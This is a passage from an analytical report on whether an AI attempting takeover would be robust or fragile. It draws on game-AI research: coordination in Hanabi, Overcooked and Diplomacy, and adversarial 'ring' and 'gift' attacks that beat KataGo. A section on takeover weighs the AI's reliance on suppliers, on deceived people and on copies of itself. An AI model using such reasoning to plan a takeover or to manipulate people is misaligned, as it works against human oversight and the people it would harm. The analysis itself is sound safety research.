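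*Regret matching* also relies on averages. After each round, the player calculates how much more each action would have earned than the mixture it used, and adds the difference to that action's running total, called its regret. It then chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their regrets. Suppose the player starts by choosing rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each, and the opponent plays paper. The regrets are −1 for rock, 0 for paper and 1 for scissors, so the player switches to scissors. If the opponent then plays rock, the regrets become 0, 2 and 1, and the player next chooses paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3.

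Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that in a two-player zero-sum game, the average policy comes within ε of equilibrium after a number of rounds that grows at worst as 1/ε². Halving the exploitability can therefore take four times as many rounds. The guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games and a few other special classes.

Practical self-play with deep networks has no such guarantee, even in zero-sum games. AlphaZero trained against its latest network, without averaging over its history. A network cannot store a separate answer for every position, and positions that self-play rarely reaches get little training. Go doesn't require randomized moves, since both players see the whole board, but an unbeatable player would still need a sound reply to every position an opponent could force.

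Bakhtin and colleagues measured how large the gap can be. Their program, DORA, learned a two-player version of Diplomacy, a board game about the conquest of Europe in which everyone moves at once. They proved that an idealised form of its algorithm, with an exact table in place of the network, converges to equilibrium. The real program averaged 87 per cent against top human players over 26 games, or 78 per cent after a correction for chance. They then froze DORA and trained an opponent only to beat it, which won 90.5 per cent of the time. An even match would give 50 per cent, so DORA's exploitability was at least 0.4 out of a possible 0.5. When DORA searched for extra moves during play, the opponent still won 85.8 per cent of the time.

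Attackers have had similar success against superhuman Go programs. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, from 2020, got its strongest agent by combining fictitious play with deep learning, but its conclusion lists reducing exploitability as an open question.

The minimax theorem alone doesn't explain why real programs succeed, because they don't play the strategies it describes. They still have a weaker advantage of zero-sum games, which is that most of their opponents' mistakes help them.

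### When a partner's mistake costs both sides

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this advantage with two small decision trees. In the zero-sum tree, the AI chooses the branch where the human's best reply leaves it with 3 points. If the human errs, the AI gets 7. In the other tree, both players receive the same payoff, and the AI chooses the branch where a good human reply would give them 8 each. If the human errs, both get 1, the worst result in the tree. An AI that wrongly expects perfect play therefore does better than it planned against an opponent but can do much worse with a partner.

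Players with shared interests can fail to coordinate even when none of them makes a mistake. Suppose two drivers who meet on a road each score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. One group of drivers trains among itself and settles on the left, while another group settles on the right. Drivers then score 1 when they meet someone from their own group, but 0 when they meet someone from the other. Both conventions are equilibria, because a driver who switches alone scores 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, players using strategies from different equilibria would still be in equilibrium with each other, but these drivers are not.

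More training would not help either group. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that self-play in a zero-sum game produces new experience because it keeps rewarding each player for finding weaknesses in the other. In a cooperative game, partners who have found something that works have no reason to look further. A driver who tossed a coin at every meeting could guarantee an average of 1/2 against anybody, but that is only half of what drivers who share a convention get with each other.

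Agents trained by self-play in a cooperative game can do badly with unfamiliar partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately agree about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one a stranger can single out. Self-play agents avoid it because they score more with their training partners on one of the other nine.

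### Strangers in Hanabi and Overcooked

Hu and colleagues tested the same idea in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players share a limited supply of hints about colour or number and try to lay the cards in order. The maximum score is 25. The researchers trained twelve agents by the same self-play method, with different random seeds and network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner read it as "play your second card".

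A remedy called *other-play* shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player during training, so that no convention can depend on a particular colour. It raised the agents' scores with partners they had not trained with to 15.32. When the agents also had to predict which cards were playable, they scored 22.07, compared with 17.65 for agents given the prediction task without other-play. All four methods scored about 24 with their own partners, so these scores did not indicate how well the agents would do with new ones.

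Agents did worse with people than with other programs. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. The same self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its success with unfamiliar agents trained the same way did not carry over to humans.

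Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used 101,096 recorded two-player games to build Hanabi partners that imitate humans. With these partners, an ordinary self-play agent averaged 10.16 points and an other-play agent 13.91. An agent trained by off-belief learning, which discourages private conventions, averaged 21.04 without using any human games. A method designed for playing with strangers can therefore earn most of the available points, at least in Hanabi. The language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when given a description of the conventions that human players use. Its scores are a poor guide to current models because it was not trained for the game and dates from early 2025.

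Carroll and colleagues tested agents with human partners in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. They compared agents trained with copies of themselves, agents trained in a population of other agents, and agents trained with a simple model of human play built from about eight recorded games per kitchen. Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about level with the better of them in the other two.

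Some failures were very simple. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent had only ever used the top one, and it waited there for soup while its human partner filled the other. Training with a human model gave a smaller advantage with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them.

They also mention another explanation, that training with a more erratic partner simply shows the agent more situations. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, give evidence that this accounts for much of the problem. They let separately trained agents play together, saved situations from those games, and used them as starting points for further self-play. No agent ever trained with a stranger. Average scores in the three kitchens where strangers had done badly were:

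| Kitchen | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, stranger | Added situations, own partner | Added situations, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Many agents that seemed unable to cooperate were therefore failing only because the situations were unfamiliar. Gessler and colleagues say the gap nearly closes in every kitchen, but that overstates the result for Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 points remains.

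Clashing conventions are still a problem when partners have to communicate. In a new version of the game, only one cook can see which recipe to make, and serving the wrong dish loses points. In one such kitchen, self-play agents scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with strangers. Training on more situations raised the score with strangers only to −17, and other-play raised it to 4. Agents trained against a population of earlier agents scored 46 with strangers, but only 64 with their own partners.

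Training in more varied environments can also help an agent cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Jha and colleagues trained an agent by self-play across a vast range of randomly generated kitchens. In tests with people, it scored higher than agents trained with many partners in a single kitchen. In a simpler game where two players must go to different squares, agents trained on varied layouts scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout they had never seen, where a perfect partner would score 0.955. Carroll and colleagues had predicted something like this, reasoning that an agent that must work everywhere might have to learn more general ways of cooperating.

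The most recent methods give agents better information about their partners. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) reward partners for attending to the same prominent objects. They report that this works better with strangers than methods that only prevent arbitrary conventions. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) have an agent infer where its partner is and what the partner tends to do when the partner is out of sight. Their method had the highest average score on each of their three benchmarks.

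In all these experiments the partners share one score, but real partners may want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained with a range of efficient partners adds onions anyway, and the mixed soup is worthless to both.

### Diplomacy with seven players

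The full game of Diplomacy has seven players whose scores always add up to the same total, so it is zero-sum as a whole, but any two players can gain together at the expense of a third. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a mix of teamwork and betrayal. An army often needs another army's support to dislodge a defender, and the support counts only if it exactly matches the first army's move. Players cannot talk in the version the paper uses, so allies depend on shared conventions.

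Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA from scratch for this version of the game, then ran games with one agent of one kind and six of another. Two of the other agents, DipNet and SearchBot, had learned from human games. Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet on more than 150,000 of them, and SearchBot, which is stronger, adds search. With seven players, an average result is a seventh of the points, or 14.3 per cent.

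| One agent | Among six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

The same method that beat top humans in the two-player game did worse than average among SearchBots, although DORA was skilled enough to do well among the weaker DipNets. Separate runs of DORA also did badly in games with each other, and Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each run had probably settled into a different equilibrium. These tests used bots that resemble human players, and no human took part. Self-play can succeed with more than two players, since it reached superhuman strength in six-player poker, but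 poker doesn't require players to find allies.

Human data made a large difference. The agent that started from human games did far better among SearchBots than DORA did. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a related approach, in which an agent searches for strong moves but is penalized for departing from a model of human play. Such agents predict human moves at least as well as agents trained only to imitate people, and they play much better.

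### Is a takeover attempt zero-sum?

A defender of the robustness inference could answer that none of this matters to a takeover, because the AI and those who resist it both want control, and whatever one side gains the other loses. On that view, self-play trains the AI for the right kind of contest, and its opponents' mistakes can only help it.

The payoffs may be close to zero-sum when the AI is in direct conflict with a single opponent, for example when it tries to break into a defended computer network. But even enemies share some interests. An AI that runs on human power stations and chips would be worse off after a war that destroyed them, so both sides could gain from a settlement.

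The bigger weakness is that the conflict would involve more than two parties. An AI without its own factories would depend on suppliers who want to be paid, on people tricked into believing they are doing ordinary work, and perhaps on other AIs with their own aims. None of them loses exactly what the AI gains, and each has to do its part correctly. If a plan needs five outsiders and each independently does what the AI intends 80 per cent of the time, the plan works only about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). Even when the total is fixed, as in seven-player Diplomacy, self-play from scratch fails to teach an agent how to find allies among strangers.

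How far this applies depends on how the AI learned. DORA had never seen a human game. Today's language models are more like the agent that started from human games, because they learn first from vast amounts of human writing and should know most human conventions. An AI might also rely on copies of itself. Six copies of DORA left almost nothing for a lone outsider, and thousands of copies of one AI could work together just as smoothly. But the DORA copies held six of the seven seats from the beginning, while an AI at the start of a takeover would hold very few. It would need outsiders most when failure would do the least harm, and the early-failure argument depends on that timing.

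Such a failure need not end the attempt. If a supplier misunderstands an order and sends the wrong part, the AI can order again. Partners also have a reason to fix mistakes. The people in the Overcooked study worked around their agents' odd habits, and a supplier who wants repeat business will ask about an order that makes no sense.

Mixed interests therefore weaken both inferences. They weaken the robustness inference more, because its evidence comes from games in which a stranger's errors usually help the program. Success in those games is almost no evidence that an AI could work with strangers. The inference is weakened less if the AI has also learned from human behaviour. The fragility inference is weaker wherever the AI deals with people who gain from its success, because its evidence comes from opponents who benefit from every mistake the program makes.

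## How superhuman game programs were beaten

The best evidence for the fragility inference comes from attacks on KataGo, a free Go program that trains by self-play much as AlphaZero did. Earlier evidence was easier to dismiss, because the simulated robots that lost to a writhing goalkeeper may not have been very good yet. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested whether great skill removes the weakness by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

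### How the attacker trained

The attacker was a program that could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its one privilege was that it could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the outputs, though it could not see the parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. KataGo's parameters stayed fixed throughout.

The attacker played its training games against KataGo instead of against itself, and it learned only from its own moves. It began with random parameters and a small network that takes about a fiftieth as much computation to run as KataGo's. An attacker that loses every game learns slowly, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. Once it could beat the newest version playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072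 simulations per move.

The attacker's tree search also differed from KataGo's. Whenever it reached a position with KataGo to move, it drew a reply from the probabilities given by KataGo's network, whereas a self-play program predicts replies with its own network. The attacker could therefore find moves that work only because KataGo answers them badly. This method treats KataGo as a player that does not search. Another version simulates KataGo's search in full, but it multiplies the attacker's computation by the number of simulations KataGo runs.

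### Passing too early

The first successful attacker trained for 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100 graphics processor), about 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional.

The attacker took one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far stronger. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules used, an area that still contained the attacker's stones did not count for KataGo, so the attacker won with its one corner.

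Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead, removed them and declared KataGo the winner. A commenter on *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an online post about the attack, objected that it only exploited technical differences between computer and human rules, but later called the matter less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these computer rules more than on any other set, and that they had switched off the features that make it follow human customs. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent, yet it won only 3 of 250 games.

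KataGo did misjudge positions under its own rules, but the mistake was about when to stop, and a little search prevented it. The attacker's win rate fell to 15 per cent when KataGo ran 8 simulations per move, and the attack stopped working at 32. If the research had ended there, it would have given the fragility inference very little support.

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this patched version, which was about as strong as the original in ordinary play. They repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and the new attacker found a weakness in how KataGo judges the fighting itself.

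### The ring attack

Connected stones of one colour form a group, and its *liberties* are the empty points next to it. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty. In the new attack, usually called the cyclic attack, the attacker builds a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then encloses the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could easily save the ring, for instance by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

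In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent before move 10. The attacker started its inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have rescued the ring until move 189. In a typical loss, its estimate stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and collapsed just before the capture.

The attack worked even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to be superhuman, which is about 128 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues report these results against the unpatched program:

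| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo. In eight of ten positions where it had made its losing move with 1,600 simulations, it found a winning move when given 500,000. But the attacker adapted to deeper search by setting traps further ahead. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations, it did not find a correct move even with a billion. Ten million simulations already take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

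The ring attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which Wang and colleagues estimate is 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. A later, higher estimate of KataGo's training lowers that share to 10 per cent. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computing by the original estimate, won 94 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

These win rates give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If each side plays black half the time, two perfect players would each win half their games. KataGo won 2.7 per cent at 4,096 simulations, so its exploitability was at least 0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473 out of a possible 0.5. Timbers and colleagues independently attacked a copy of AlphaZero. They won 90 per cent of games when it did not search and 65 per cent when it ran 800 simulations, so its exploitability with 800 simulations was at least 0.15. Wang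 and colleagues estimate that this copy's strength was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman.

The attacker itself is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, which may have handicapped it, although the researchers doubt that a better model would have helped much.

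Novices beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. This is a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, and it occurs even at KataGo's level of play. According to one theory that Wang and colleagues cite, such cycles should fade as players improve. In one respect, greater skill even made KataGo more vulnerable. Partway through its training, before it settled on rings, the attacker got better at beating strong versions of KataGo and worse at beating a very early one. The early version made many needless defensive moves, and some of them happened to save it.

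### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's author, proposed an explanation in an online discussion, *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo used a *convolutional network*, in which each point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours at each layer. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone. If a stone receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty of its own, it can pass a count of four to the west.

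Counting liberties by passing messages from stone to stone works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, because each message stops at the end of a branch. In a ring, a message can go round again. Suppose a ring has 20 stones and 5 liberties, and a message moves one stone per layer. After 20 layers the message has counted 5 liberties. After 40 it has counted the same 5 twice, for a total of 10, which would make a group in serious danger look safe.

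A correct method would have to track where each liberty came from. Wu thinks this would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, while large rings in any danger probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. Small rings are common but cause no trouble. Self-play therefore puts almost no pressure on the network to learn the correct method.

One participant doubted this account, because KataGo solves other problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu answered that this supports the account. If someone edits the position to break the ring but leaves the inner group surrounded, the error usually disappears. Wang and colleagues found the same when they changed the colour of a single stone. The change barely affected the score or the best moves, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Wu was a little over 70 per cent confident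 that the account is broadly right.

### Other programs and human players

The attacker trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1 per cent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never win. The attacker was at a disadvantage because it used KataGo's network to predict both programs' moves. Wu gave ring positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and all three misjudged the rings badly. The win rates were therefore probably low more because the attack was tuned to KataGo than because the other programs were any better at judging rings.

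People can carry out the attack without a computer's help during play. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it by studying records of the attacker's games. His recipe was to:

1. build an inner group and let the program surround it;
2. enclose the resulting ring;
3. make its capture certain before the program reacts;
4. hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

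In a game against KataGo with 100,000 simulations per move, he had set up the inner group by move 36 and enclosed the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay that teaches players the technique, advises them to start filling the ring's liberties even if the race looks hopeless, because the program will often play somewhere else.

*Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program still had enough points to win. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top human player beat practically anyone. He won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero with 4,096 simulations. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs.

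KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. A computer needed about a million games to find the ring attack, but once it had been described, a good player could learn to use it with some study. Some participants in the online discussion therefore thought the computer deserved the credit for the human wins, while others compared Pelrine to a chess player who prepares with an engine.

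### Three defences

KataGo's developers started training it on ring positions in December 2022. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 400 games against a new version of KataGo that ran 1,600 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings. Gleave and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that neither they nor Wu had fixed the problem.

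Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, systematically tested three defences. They considered Go a favourable case for defence because the programs were already far better than people, an attacker has few legal moves, and the defenders knew exactly which attack to stop.

#### Training on planted positions

KataGo's developers also used this method. They started some self-play games from ring positions, at first 0.08 per cent of games and later a few tenths of a per cent. A version from December 2023 had trained this way for a year and no longer lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new ring attacker that beat it in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations.

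KataGo was also vulnerable to a different attack, the *gift attack*. KataGo gives up two stones because it expects to capture one in return. But the *superko* rule forbids that capture because it would recreate an earlier board position, and the attacker uses the turn KataGo has lost to revive a dead group. The attacker won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 simulations, but did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

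In February 2024 the developers added positions from both attacks. By May the new ring attacker's win rate had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attacker's from 91 to 0 per cent. Another 293 GPU-days of training then produced an attacker that used larger rings and won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations.

#### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, the researchers trained a version of KataGo until it could beat the current attacker, trained a new attacker against that version, and repeated this nine times. During each defence phase, 18 per cent of the games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. The defender soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the attacker at 256 simulations, but it rarely reached 100 per cent.

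The last attacker still won 42 per cent of games against the final defender at 65,536 simulations. A separate attacker, trained without playing any of the earlier defenders, also ended up using rings. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The training made KataGo harder to attack but somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original version won 66 per cent of games against the hardened one when both used 4,096 simulations.

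#### A different kind of network

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's suggestion that convolution caused the weakness. They trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations, and it won two of three games against professionals. Without further training, the original ring attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against the program when it used 512 simulations. After about 400 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78 per cent of games against the program when it used 65,536.

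The results side by side, with the attacker's total training as a share of the victim's:

| Defence | Attack | Attacker's share of computing | Win rate (simulations per move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted positions, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| Planted positions, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% (512) |
| Planted positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
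| Nine rounds | Ring, final attacker | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

The last share is so high because the transformer had little training and because the figure includes all of the original attacker's training against KataGo. The attacker's extra training alone took less computing than the transformer's training.

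The transformer result counts against convolution as the main cause, although Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might do better. It does not count against the other half of Wu's explanation, that self-play produces too few rings to learn from. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, in which two copies of a program can share a blind spot.

Wu expanded on this point in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of this work. Rings vary in size, in liberties, in the state of the group inside and in many other ways, and there are too many combinations to plant in training one by one. The network does not seem to apply enough of what it learned from ordinary fights to these cases. An attacker needs only one combination that works. Human players see them all as the same trick, and an amateur can almost always defend against any of them by capturing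 the inner group.

Wu also attributes the gift attack's success to rarity. The shape used in the attack is common in ordinary games and nearly always harmless. KataGo receives the superko rule as an input, but its output in these positions did not change when Wu changed the rule. KataGo had probably learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters.

### Leagues of opponents

If self-play lacks variety, training against several kinds of opponent might help. Wang and colleagues mention one possible remedy, the league of agents used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar's main agents played against themselves, past versions and *exploiters*, agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. DeepMind periodically returned exploiters to an earlier state so that they would look for new weaknesses. In 2019 AlphaStar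 reached the game's Grandmaster level, above 99.8 per cent of ranked players.

That ranking measures average play, so it doesn't show how AlphaStar would do against an attacker trained to beat it. The nine rounds in Go used a similar idea on a smaller scale and made attacks harder without stopping them. Their main limit was the compute needed to train attackers. The nine attackers took 5,114 GPU-days to train, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days for the nine defenders, so a way to generate varied attacks with less compute could allow much more thorough training.

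Public matches test a program less thoroughly than an attacker trained to beat it. In April 2019 OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2, and the program won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games. The human teams had only a few days to look for weaknesses and no access to the program's neural network. KataGo had been in public use for years before a trained attacker exploited a flaw to beat it 97 per cent of the time, so OpenAI Five's record doesn't show that it had no such flaw.

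### The position since 2024

The newest KataGo version in these tests dates from May 2024. That month, its developers began releasing a larger, stronger kind of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. They mention ResTNet, a 2024 network that combines convolution with a transformer. It handles ring positions better but is still vulnerable to them.

Later work has also looked for ways to find flaws that use fewer resources. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the KataGo attack and contrasts it with MADRID, a method that needs no trained attacker. MADRID searches directly for a varied set of situations in which an agent does badly, and it works with any kind of agent. This could make it easier to supply the variety that self-play lacks, but MADRID hasn't been shown to work as a defence in Go.

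It is therefore uncertain whether the latest KataGo would withstand a new attack. Past results favour the attackers, since the versions of May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 had all trained on ring positions, yet each lost many games to newly trained opponents.

### What the attacks leave untested

The experiments strongly support premises F1 and F2 of the fragility inference. Programs far stronger than any human made gross errors on a normal board under normal rules, and an attacker given a small fraction of their training could reliably cause those errors. Neither greater skill nor any defence the researchers tried removed the problem. Extending these results to an AI that reshapes the world goes beyond the experiments in two ways.

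No victim program learned during an attack. KataGo could fall into the same trap a thousand times, so the attacker had unlimited practice against a fixed opponent. When the developers responded, the old attacks soon became almost useless. The nine rounds came closest to a contest between two learners, but each side stayed fixed while the other trained. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defender that updates while the attacker is learning. They did not test one, but known attacks were easy to defend against, which gives some reason to think it would do better than the frozen programs.

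KataGo also placed the stones of the ring because an opponent lured it into doing so, not in pursuit of its own plans. Dangerous rings hardly ever arise in ordinary games. An AI in a world it had changed might meet its weak points just as rarely if nobody steered it towards them.

Rare flaws can still matter over a long enough campaign. If each stage of a plan independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a fatal flaw, the plan would have about an even chance of failing within 700 stages. It would also have a 90 per cent chance of getting through the first 100 stages, which may be enough to do catastrophic harm.

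## Whether anything is searching for the AI's weaknesses

The inference that the AI would be fragile does not distinguish between situations an attacker has searched for, like the ring-shaped groups of stones used to beat KataGo, and situations that are merely unfamiliar. Its strength depends on how often an agent would by chance reach situations that expose its flaws, and on whether anything other than an opponent could lead it to them.

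### Average case and worst case

Let f(x) be the probability that an agent fails badly in situation x, and let D be the distribution of situations it meets. Its *average-case* failure rate is the mean of f(x) over D. Its *worst-case* failure rate is the highest f(x) in any situation that could occur, however unlikely. Someone who searches for weaknesses and finds a situation with f(x) = 1 knows that the worst-case rate is 1, but has learned almost nothing about the average-case rate.

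Even in a simple task, a network can make no errors on random test points and still make errors on points found by a search for its weaknesses. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a neural network to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. The researchers then moved points along their own sphere in whichever direction most increased the network's loss. This search found errors, even though every point was still on one of the two spheres that the network had trained on.

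The errors were close to ordinary points. The mean distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues prove that some closeness is unavoidable. If a model misclassifies a share e of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

z(e) / √n

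where z(e) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability e. For n = 500, this gives 0.10 if the model gets one point in a hundred wrong and 0.21 if it gets one in a million wrong. A ten-thousandfold improvement in average performance therefore only doubles the distance that an attacker has to cover. But a random move along the sphere, of whatever length, still lands on an error only once in a million times.

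Ordinary training can even widen the gap between average and worst-case performance. In another experiment, Gilmer and colleagues started a simpler network with settings that made no errors, then trained it further. Its average loss fell, but its worst-case loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 training steps the search could find errors.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, argues in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that if an adversary trying to make a system fail can't do it, randomness won't do it either. A successful attack, however, doesn't show that the system is likely to fail by chance, because an adversary can reliably beat a system that would almost never fail that way.

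### A flaw that one game in a million reaches

Suppose a Go program has a single flaw, and an ordinary game reaches it with probability one in a million. The probability that it appears at least once in N games is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N

| Ordinary games | Chance that the flaw appears |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

An opponent who knows the flaw and can steer the game towards it will reach it almost every time. If steering works in 97 per cent of games, roughly the ring attacker's win rate, the flaw appears about 9,700 times in 10,000 games, compared with an average of 0.01 times by chance alone.

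Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured this kind of gap in simulated robots. They trained a humanoid to stay on its feet, then looked for starting poses that would make it fall. A typical agent fell about once in 110,000 random attempts. The researchers also trained a second network to predict falls, using records of earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. When they used this network to choose the poses, they found a fall after about 33 attempts. In a driving simulator, random testing needed about 1,000 attempts to find a crash, and the guided search needed 5.

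The calculation assumes there is only one flaw. If a program had 1,000 flaws of the same rarity, about one ordinary game in a thousand would reach one of them, and 10,000 games would almost certainly expose several. A successful attack proves that at least one flaw exists but doesn't show how many there are. The program's record in ordinary use is better evidence of that number. KataGo's many users had not noticed a fatal weakness in years of play, so its flaws can't have been common in the games they played.

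The number of attempts matters too. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that developers test models on far fewer queries than users will later send, so behaviour that never appeared in testing can still appear in use. If many copies of an AI made ten billion decisions between them, a flaw that affects one decision in a million would appear about 10,000 times. Most plans could still succeed after a few bad decisions by individual copies, but even one might ruin a plan that depends on secrecy.

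### Change that needs no searcher

So far the distribution D has stayed the same, but a transformed world would replace it with a new one, D′. If no situation becomes more than k times as likely as before, the average failure rate can rise at most k-fold. With k = 100, a rate of one in a million rises to at most one in ten thousand. This limit doesn't hold if D′ includes situations that D never produces. A broad enough change could move most situations outside training at once, and the AI could then fail often even if nothing was searching for its weaknesses.

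*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) treats unusual events and deliberate attacks as separate problems for this reason. One of its examples of an unusual event is the Flash Crash of 2010. Automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, and their own trades then produced the conditions in which they failed. This feedback loop wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

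Robot control provides direct measurements of broad, unaimed change. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They changed one aspect of the scene at a time, without looking for changes that would defeat a particular model. *RoboSeed* (2026) ran a newer model, ABot-M0, on the same set of changes. The success rates, in per cent, include:

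| Model | Original scene | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | New lighting | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
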